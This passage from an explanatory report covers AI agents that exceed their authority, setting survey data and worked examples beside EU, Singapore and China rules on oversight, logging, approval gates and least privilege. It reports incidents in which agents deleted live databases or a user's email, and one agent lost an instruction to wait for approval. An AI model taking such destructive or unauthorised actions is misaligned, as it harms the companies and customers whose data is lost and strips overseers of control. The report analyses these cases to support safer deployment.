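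"Rogue" in the headlines therefore means a breach of policy with some effect. That would include an agent that gave a customer too large a discount, but not one that read confidential files without anybody noticing. The UK figure may also come from a small sample. MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* reports that an earlier Harris Poll survey for Dataiku had 75 British respondents out of 600. With a sample of that size, 53% would be about 40 people, and the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points. That would still leave the UK above the overall figure, but the difference might arise because British companies detect more breaches or have stricter policies.

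Another survey, for the security company Cequence, shows how much the result depends on what counts as exceeding authority. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 65% of 202 technology and security leaders had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, but only 29% reported a measurable impact. Another 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. Together these groups make up about 65%, so more than half of the leaders behind the headline figure seem to have seen only near-misses. The highest figure comes from a press release, carried by AAP (2026), about a study by Economist Enterprise with support from Rubrik, which sells data security and backup software.

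| Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | A breach of policy that affected the business or customers | 31% (UK: 53%) |
| Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | An action outside the intended scope | 65% |
| SailPoint | Companies that use AI agents | Unexpected behaviour, such as unauthorised access | 80% |
| Rubrik | More than 800 business respondents | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

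All four sponsors sell products that companies might buy to control agents. This gives them a reason to ask broad questions and publicise high figures, though it does not make the answers false. None of the shares measures how often agents fail, because a company with one incident in a million tasks answers "yes" just like a company with one every day. Large companies with many agents will tend to answer "yes" however careful they are.

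Many respondents also lack the records to answer accurately. In the Cequence survey, 47% had no reliable list of their agents, and 46% could not easily reconstruct what an agent had done in the past 30 days. Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% applied least privilege when they set agents up. These surveys are probably better evidence of how companies manage their agents than of how often the agents exceed their authority.

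### From violations to harm

A violation rate per run is not a rate of harm, because many violations are trivial or easy to reverse. An example with invented figures shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the shoe shop's refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and oversteps in 5% of them, and that the shop cannot undo 2% of those violations:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 permanent mistake a day

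The shop has a second agent that maintains its databases. It also carries out 1,000 tasks a day and oversteps in only 1% of them, but its violations include deletions, and the shop cannot undo 30% of them:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 3 permanent mistakes a day

The database agent exceeds its authority a fifth as often as the refund agent but makes three times as many permanent mistakes. Each of its mistakes may also cost far more.

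The share of irreversible violations depends largely on the systems the agent can reach. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions lowered that share for every agent that uses the service, without any change to a model. A regulator who looked only at violation rates would miss this improvement.

### What nobody publishes

To estimate how much harm agents do, a regulator would need the number of tasks they carry out, broken down by the kind of access they have. It would also need the number of violations, including harmless ones and near-misses, and the share that the company could not reverse. For each violation, it would need to know which model and harness the agent used, what limits were in place and who discovered the problem. Who discovered it matters because a company that finds most violations through customer complaints is probably missing many others. Requiring companies to report serious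 incidents would give the regulator more cases, but not the number of tasks.

Providers and deployers each hold only part of the information needed to measure how often agents exceed their authority. A provider may have a record that its agent deleted a table, but usually cannot tell whether the customer wanted it deleted. The deployer knows what it authorised and what damage the mistake caused, but sees only its own agents. The information providers publish is also incomplete. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux mentioned "a handful" of reports of files deleted by GPT-5.6, but did not give the number of sessions. Anthropic has published how often users approve Claude Code's requests, but not how often its actions go beyond what users wanted.

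A regulator could ask a few large deployers for a random sample of agent records and have people judge them, as Zhang and colleagues did on a small scale. The regulator would first need an agreed definition of a violation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human checker counted the extra details as a violation, but the model that judged the runs did not.

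## What does European Union law require when an agent acts?

The European Union has no law specifically for AI agents, but two binding regulations cover much of what they do. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects personal data whatever technology handles it. Neither lists the permissions an agent may have. The AI Act's rules on human oversight, logs and incident reports cover only "high-risk" systems, and most of these rules take effect on December 2, 2027 at the earliest. A European company whose agent deletes customer records today is therefore more likely to have broken the GDPR than the AI Act.

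### How the AI Act covers agents

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, published on its help site for companies, the European Commission argues that two existing definitions are enough. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Such outputs include issuing a refund or deleting a database table. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, as can the large language model inside most agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took a similar position in April 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*.

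The duties on an agent's provider and deployer therefore depend on the model inside it and on its use. Some duties apply widely, including to the shoe shop's refund agent. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and since August 2, 2026 a provider must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers of those models. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in that group.

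None of these duties limits which accounts or databases an agent can reach. The rules that come closest are those for high-risk systems.

### Which agents are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an independent safety check, such as a medical device.

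A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test is harder to apply to a general agent than to a program that only ranks job candidates. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted them. The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

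A provider can avoid high-risk classification if its system does only minor work in a listed area, such as sorting applications into a searchable database. But the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the draft guidelines treat an agentic system as a whole, so a provider cannot avoid classification by dividing a hiring agent into steps that look harmless. Adding human approval does not change the classification either because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, high-risk systems are required to have human oversight.

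A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. The law firm CMS gives an example in its *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted. A recruiter who uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate or summarise CVs remains a deployer. If the recruiter's company uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system.

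An agent's access affects its classification much less. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, explains that an AI system counts as high-risk in critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a government has designated the operator as critical. A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre can qualify, but a tool that manages trouble tickets or optimises the network does not. By the same reasoning, an agent that maintains the centre's databases would probably not be high-risk, even if it could delete every customer's data.

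### Article 14: oversight of a running system

Suppose a company uses an agent to read job applications, reject some candidates by email and invite the others to interviews. This is a high-risk use, so the agent's provider will have to comply with *Article 14* on human oversight (European Commission edition, updated to July 27, 2026).

**Paragraph 1** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Somebody must be able to follow the hiring agent's work as it happens, so a report at the end of the month would not be enough.

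Article 14(2) of the AI Act limits the aim of human oversight to preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This covers the risk that an agent unfairly rejects a job candidate, but not the loss when an agent wastes the company's advertising budget.

**Paragraph 3** requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act does not define levels of autonomy or set a threshold at which a person must approve an action. But an agent that sends rejections overnight needs stronger measures than one that drafts them for a recruiter. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a cap on the number of emails it sends, or specify one for the deployer to put in place, such as a credential that gives access only to current applications.

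**Paragraph 4** lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

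The fourth ability suits a system that gives advice, because a recruiter can ignore a bad recommendation. When an agent's output is an action, a person may have no time to disregard it and no way to reverse it. For example, a recruiter can withdraw a rejection email, but the candidate may already have read it.

The requirement to stop in a safe state is more useful for agents. Summer Yue could not stop her email agent from her phone, and a high-risk system with that defect would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. The stop procedure should also hold any rejections the hiring agent has already queued. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change could leave the data in worse condition than letting the change finish, so the provider has to plan for interruption.

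Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify each identification, with exceptions for policing and border control. Other high-risk agents may act without prior approval if the oversight is otherwise adequate.

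The Act's closest wording to a limit on permissions is in a recital, an explanatory note that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties itself. *Recital 73*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, states that, where appropriate, a system should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A payment limit in the bank's software would meet that description, unlike a written instruction to the model. The recital does not specify which constraints an agent needs, so a provider could respond to greater autonomy with narrower access, closer monitoring or an approval gate.

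### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, so the provider's advice could become a binding limit on access. If the instructions for the hiring agent require a credential that cannot open staff records, a company that uses an administrator's login instead has probably broken Article 26. If the instructions do not mention credentials, the deployer has more freedom.

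The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For an agent, authority should include the power to revoke its permissions during a task. A junior recruiter who can see the hiring agent make mistakes but has to wait for the IT department to disconnect it lacks the authority to oversee it.

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report using agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access management system assumed that each user was an employee with a defined job. It had no process for giving an agent only the permissions a task needed, so the agents' accounts had far more than that, and access reviews found permissions that no role justified. Guda and colleagues also argue that an agent fails to comply with Article 14 if no person has the power to stop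 it, even if nobody attacks it.

Deployers must monitor the system while they use it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must inform people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. The hiring company would have to tell candidates about the agent, but would not be required to say which of their records it can open.

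### Logs and incident reports

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

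These rules do not expressly require a log to show which credential an agent used, who authorised an action or whether anybody approved it. A company could therefore log thousands of events and still be unable to explain any of them. Guda and colleagues' agents, for example, recorded each use of a tool, but nobody could connect the records to the decisions about particular applicants. This problem was found in an internal audit, not in a test of the system's defences.

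Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
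- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the European Commission's edition of *Article 73*, the provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Before it informs the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that hurries to replace the model after an incident could destroy evidence about why its agent acted as it did.

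A provider does not have to report an incident merely because an agent exceeded its permission. If the hiring agent opened confidential staff records and changed nothing, the provider would have to report it only if the consequences met the definition, for example because the access breached the staff's right to privacy. The provider would also not have to report an attempted action that an approval gate stopped.

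Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities under Article 55, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This duty applies whether or not the agent built on the model is high-risk.

### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation has been in force since July 27, 2026.

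| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans on harmful uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the hiring agent |
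| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The European Union says it delayed the requirements because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, as were the national bodies that should supervise and assess those companies. It argues that starting on time would have raised costs without that support in place. CMS makes the same argument and adds that some member states had not designated the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Article 14, for example, requires a provider to match oversight to a system's autonomy, but without a standard the provider has to guess what an authority will accept.

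Critics answered that people would go without protection while companies used these systems to make decisions about them. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about postponing the main high-risk duties while AI was changing so quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some of those duties.

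The new dates also extend an exemption for systems already on the market before their deadline. These systems do not have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and further copies of the same type and model are exempt too. Public authorities and their providers have until August 2, 2030 to make their systems comply. CMS describes the exemption as a strategically valuable opportunity for companies, and critics are worried about much the same thing. The exemption may be less useful to providers of agents than to other companies, because a provider that replaces the underlying model every few months would have trouble showing that the design had not changed significantly.

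Missing standards are a convincing reason for some delay, but a delay does not guarantee that companies will be ready in 2027. The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards. As Paul, Weiss points out, legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start whether or not the standards exist.

The timing of Article 73 is less clear. The artificialintelligenceact.eu edition of *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. The Omnibus postponed a different chapter of the Act, which contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so Article 73 probably has no systems to cover until those rules apply. The Commission's guidance on the article was due in August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in an overview written after the Omnibus.

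### A worked case: the deleted customer database

Suppose the shoe shop is in Rotterdam and uses a coding agent to maintain its website. On a Tuesday afternoon, the agent mistakenly deletes the live customer database while clearing out a test system. The database holds the names, addresses and orders of 40,000 people. The shop's staff confirm the loss at 3 p.m.

The agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Its purpose is to write and maintain software, which is not one of the uses in Annex III, and the shop does not operate critical infrastructure. Articles 14, 26 and 73 would therefore not apply to this deletion, even after December 2027. The agent could count as high-risk if the provider had advertised it for every kind of office work, including hiring, without excluding high-risk uses.

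The GDPR applies because the database contains personal data. The shop is the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it cannot pass that role to the agent. A hosting company that stores the data for the shop is a processor.

#### Is it a breach?

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction" of personal data, among other results. The definition does not require an attacker, so the shop could have had a breach even though no outsider broke in and the agent used a valid credential. European data protection authorities also count the accidental deletion of data as a breach, and even a temporary loss of access can be one.

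#### Was the security adequate?

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, given the available technology and the cost. This includes being able to restore access to data promptly after an incident, and testing the security measures regularly. The article does not mention least privilege, but an authority would have good reason to ask why an agent working on a test system could delete live data. It would also ask whether the shop had a separate backup and had ever tried to restore it.

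The deletion alone does not prove that the security was inadequate. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that a breach is not enough to show that security measures were inappropriate. The court also held that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. The shop would be in a strong position if it had restricted the agent's credential and kept a tested backup. It would have little to show if its only protection was an instruction to be careful.

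Article 32 also requires controllers and processors to take steps to ensure that any "natural person" under their authority who can access personal data uses it only as the controller instructs. An agent is not a natural person, so the shop's duty to control it has to come from the general requirement of appropriate security.

#### Whom must the shop tell?

Article 33 gives the shop 72 hours to notify the Dutch data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The period starts when the shop becomes aware of the breach, so the deadline is 3 p.m. on Friday. Under Article 34, the shop must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It has to keep a record of the breach in every case. The rules would probably apply as follows:

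| What happens next | Notify the authority? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop restores all the data from a backup within an hour | Probably not | No |
| Three months of orders and returns are gone, and customers cannot prove what they are owed | Yes | Probably not |
| The database belongs to a clinic, which cannot see its patients' medication for two days | Yes | Yes |

The shop may send an incomplete notification and add details later. This helps after an agent incident because first accounts are often wrong, as they were at Replit and PocketOS. PocketOS held bookings for car rental companies, so it would probably have been a processor under the GDPR. It would have had to inform those companies without undue delay, and each would then have decided whether to notify an authority.

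A company that breaks Articles 32 to 34 of the GDPR can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act leaves these duties in place. If a high-risk system destroyed personal data, its provider might have to report a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act, and the company using it might have to report a breach under the GDPR.

The notification rules may become less strict. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to require notification to the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. Paul, Weiss noted in July 2026 that the GDPR changes were going through a separate legislative process. If they pass as proposed, the shop might not have to report losing three months of orders at all.

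### When an agent decides about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It would apply to the hiring agent if that agent rejected candidates on its own, but not to the deletion of the database, because the agent in that case made no decision about any customer.

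A company may still leave such a decision to software if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Further limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Whether Article 22 covers the refund agent depends on what the agent decides. If it refuses a €60 refund, the effect is probably too small for the article to apply, although a customer could argue that the refusal denies a legal right to the money. Article 22 is more likely to cover an agent that closes customers' accounts, and it clearly covers one that refuses loans.

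Putting a person at the end of the process does not always avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that ranks applicants for a manager who almost always follows the ranking. European data protection regulators also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. A manager who approves every rejection without reading the application would not satisfy them.

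Article 22 is the closest these two regulations come to a general rule about which decisions a company may not leave entirely to an agent. But it protects the person affected by a decision and does not restrict the agent's technical access. An agent could comply with Article 22 by referring every loan refusal to an employee and still hold a credential that can delete the bank's loan records.

### Does a coding agent fall through the AI Act?

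A company that uses a coding agent with full access to a production system has few duties under the AI Act. Under the draft guidelines, neither the breadth of that access nor the amount of data the agent could destroy makes it high-risk. The Act does not require the company to provide a stop button, keep logs, assign a competent overseer or report a deletion. The company does have to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus made clear that this does not require any specific level of knowledge.

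The provider has less freedom if the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, because it must then manage the risks of the model's autonomous abilities and report serious incidents. Those duties could make the model less likely to overstep, which would help every company that uses it. They would not have changed Railway's tokens or separated Replit's databases, because the agents in those cases got their access from other parts of the system.

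One defence of this arrangement is that the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. When a company's agent deletes the company's own files, the company bears most of the loss, so it already has a strong reason to prevent it. Contracts and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can deal with some of the rest. But the PocketOS deletion also harmed the rental companies' customers, who had not chosen to use an agent and would have lost just as much if the agent's purpose had been on the high-risk list.

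The GDPR fills much of this gap for personal data. Larger companies in sectors such as energy, banking and cloud services may also have security and reporting duties under the NIS2 Directive or the Digital Operational Resilience Act, two EU laws on cybersecurity. A small manufacturer whose agent deletes its machine designs could fall outside all of these laws. A private individual could too, since the AI Act sets no deployer duties for purely personal use and the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. If Yue had been a European using the agent on her own mailbox, neither regulation would have required her to limit it to read-only access.

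## What do the frameworks written specifically for agents require?

Singapore, China and the United States have each published a government document specifically about AI agents. Singapore's is voluntary guidance for companies. China's is official policy, but it contains no penalties and leaves most details to later rules. The American document is a draft in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly asks for advice. None of the three sets a fine for a company whose agent exceeds its permission. But they directly address questions that the EU's AI Act leaves open, such as which credentials an agent should hold and which of its actions a person should approve.

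### Singapore: guidance for companies that deploy agents

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published version 1.5 on May 20 and updated it on June 5. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that build their own agents or buy them.

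IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). A company can adjust the two separately. One coding agent might search and read any file on its own but be unable to change any. Another might modify files and browse the web, but only after a person approves each step.

Before deploying an agent, a company should estimate how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. A mistake is more likely if the task is complex, if the agent has a lot of autonomy, or if it reads content from outside the company. The harm depends on what data the agent can see, whether it can change anything, and whether somebody could undo the change.

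Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests this way. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to production systems and permissions. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. That is questionable, because withdrawing access given by mistake does not undo what somebody read in the meantime.

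#### Limits on tools and a separate identity

IMDA recommends least privilege and prefers limits that work even if the model does not follow instructions. It advises companies to block tools an agent should not use and to build any fixed procedure the agent must follow into the software. Instructions to the model are a weaker protection, so companies should supplement them with monitoring or human review.

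Each agent should have its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically and that the company links to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA also wants companies to issue and track all these identities in one central system. Cequence's survey found that many companies fall short of this.

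An agent's authorisation should normally expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to transfer it. People should generally not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies several of these rules to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. A protected part of the computer's hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent receives only reference codes in place of salaries and bank details. Such a credential can specify amounts and purposes, which ordinary access tokens usually don't.

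#### Checkpoints for human approval

IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work
- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount

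An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. A yes or no is enough for simple actions, but a reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan before the agent carries it out. For high-risk actions, a company can require the reviewer to give a written reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

IMDA recommends auditing the reviewers as well, by measuring how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it, or that most requests are harmless. A company could tell which by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer would refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

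GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding assistants in October 2025, starting with its own employees and lower-risk systems. At first, it did not let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It found that frequent approvals tired users, and now lets them choose a sandbox where the agent can run some commands without asking.

#### Testing whether the limits hold

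IMDA advises companies to test an agent's whole sequence of actions before deployment, including whether it calls the right tools with the right permissions. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, did this for an internal system at City Developments Limited, a property company. Its testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about data those accounts were not authorised to access. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised users received, to check for leaks.

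Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In a trial on social assistance applications, the agent often included personal details that were not needed. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. An access limit would not prevent this mistake, because the agent needed some of the applicant's data to do its job.

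#### Responsibility along the chain of suppliers

Under IMDA's framework, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does. IMDA divides the work among the organisation's product and security teams, its users, and its leaders, who decide what agents may be used for.

Outside the organisation, the chain includes the model developer, the platform the agent runs on, the companies that supply its tools, and the company that assembles these into a product. IMDA tells deployers to use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. They should also ask whether a supplier offers narrowly limited keys, a separate identity for each agent and a record of its tool calls. If the supplier doesn't offer these, they should consider another one or give the agent less access.

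MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts where suppliers' agents can work. By default, an agent that comes with a piece of office software may work only inside that software, because its vendor is unlikely to have tested it on MSD's other systems.

### What changed in Singapore's later edition

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 adds guidance on choosing between technical controls and instructions to the model, and on reviewing changes to an agent after deployment. It also covers risks from several agents working together, such as competing companies' pricing agents settling on higher prices without being told to. Other additions are advice to measure reviewers' rejection rates and response times, and a distinction between companies that provide a platform and those that build an agent on it.

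The new edition also includes 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, and a summary of a longer study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that OpenClaw has by default the same access as the user account that installed it, so it can open any file the user can, including stored passwords and keys. IMDA recommends running it on a separate device or cloud system, with its own accounts, and using several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything.

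The OpenClaw study is more specific than the framework about approval and revocation. It recommends that companies enforce approvals through software where possible, because instructions to the model "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". Yue suspects this is how her agent lost her instruction to wait. To test an approval gate, a company can ask the agent to clean up a folder, then check that the agent shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.

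IMDA advises running the means of stopping the agent, its logs and its network rules on a separate system that the agent cannot change. It also advises against giving the agent real credentials. Instead, the agent sends a request with a placeholder, and an intermediary program replaces the placeholder with a credential that works briefly and only for a narrow purpose. The company should revoke the credential after use. Using an intermediary would also make it easier to cut off an agent during a task, because each new request would have to go through it.

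Two weeks later, the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, referred users to the study. It is also advice, and companies may have trouble following all of it because, as IMDA acknowledges, standard ways to give agents finely graded access are still being developed. A company may have to build its own.

The framework's case studies also show how much discretion voluntary guidance leaves to companies. Most are companies' accounts of their own systems. Stability Solutions, a data company, designed its 26 internal agents to have "access to as much information as possible", which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. IMDA published the description without objection, in a case study about the stricter limits on the company's one public-facing agent.

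### China: three classes of decision

On May 8, 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation.

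The Opinions are meant to promote the use of agents as well as control them. Half of the 38 points describe uses the government wants to encourage, from factory scheduling to court paperwork. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited a national target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar products by 2027. The official also listed unauthorised actions, privacy leaks and loss of control among the risks that made the policy necessary.

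Point 6 deals with permission. It calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users must keep the right to know about the decisions the agent makes itself and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed what the user has authorised. A final say is of little use after an irreversible action, so point 6, read strictly, would keep most permanent deletions out of the third class.

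The Opinions give no examples of any class, provide no test for sorting decisions into the classes, and do not name the body that should sort them. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans, and point 6 does not settle any of these cases. The three classes may not be a complete list, because another translation, Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced*, lists them after "such as".

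It is also unclear how long an authorisation lasts. One of IMDA's case studies describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which may read files without approval. A user's permission to edit files ends with the session, but approval of a command can apply permanently to a project. The user has authorised the agent in both cases, though permanent approval gives it far more freedom. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

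The three agencies also want developers to build tools that enforce such boundaries by detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's prohibited behaviour, and that help to recover from it. They propose exploring a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and let people look up their developers. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts believe that spending limits, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms can contain agents, and that American fears of losing control of them are sometimes exaggerated.

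### Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors

Point 11 of the Opinions sets out stricter treatment for sensitive sectors and key industries. There, the Cyberspace Administration and the regulator for the sector will decide which uses of agents to allow. They can then apply three measures:

- **Filing:** the company gives the authorities information about its product. China already has filing requirements for generative AI models.
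- **Testing:** somebody checks the agent against security and other standards.
- **Recall:** the company withdraws a defective product. For an agent, this could mean switching it off or replacing it with an earlier version, but the Opinions do not explain which.

For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and routine office work, the agencies rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on app stores and industry associations to set rules.

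Point 11 does not list the sensitive sectors, but likely candidates are healthcare, transport, media and public security, where Point 3 supports mandatory standards. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for agents that control financial risk, approve government applications or assist courts.

The agencies intend to grade agents by potential impact as well as use. This could matter for a coding agent with full access to a production system. The EU's AI Act would probably not treat such an agent as high-risk, but a Chinese regulator could treat it strictly because of the damage it could do. The text would not prevent the regulator from classing the agent's work as routine office work instead.

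### What is binding in China now?

The Opinions bind companies very little by themselves. In China, "opinions" are policy documents that set goals for government bodies. The Opinions contain no starting date, penalties or procedure for filing an agent. Under point 11, regulators must carry out filing, testing and recall in accordance with laws and standards, so a company's duties depend on those laws and standards.

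Xinhua, the state news agency, calls China's document on AI agents "guidelines" in its English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), by the policy research company Trivium China, describes it as high-level opinions. AlgeriaTech, citing Forbes, points out that China does not yet have a finished recall law for agents and that much of the enforcement system is still being written.

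Existing laws do bind companies that use agents. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, explains that China's AI rules rest on its cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. If an agent discloses customers' records, the company can be in breach of them whatever the status of the Opinions. More legislation may follow. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI laws in its 2026 work plan.

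There is no public sign that Chinese authorities had penalised a company or recalled an agent under the Opinions by December 2026. The Legal 500 reports that the authorities have moved from writing AI rules to actively supervising companies, but this refers to AI in general. In April 2026, Chinese investment officials blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, an agent company, and ordered the companies to undo it. That decision came before the Opinions and concerned who could own Manus, not what its agents may do.

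### NIST: adapting existing identity standards

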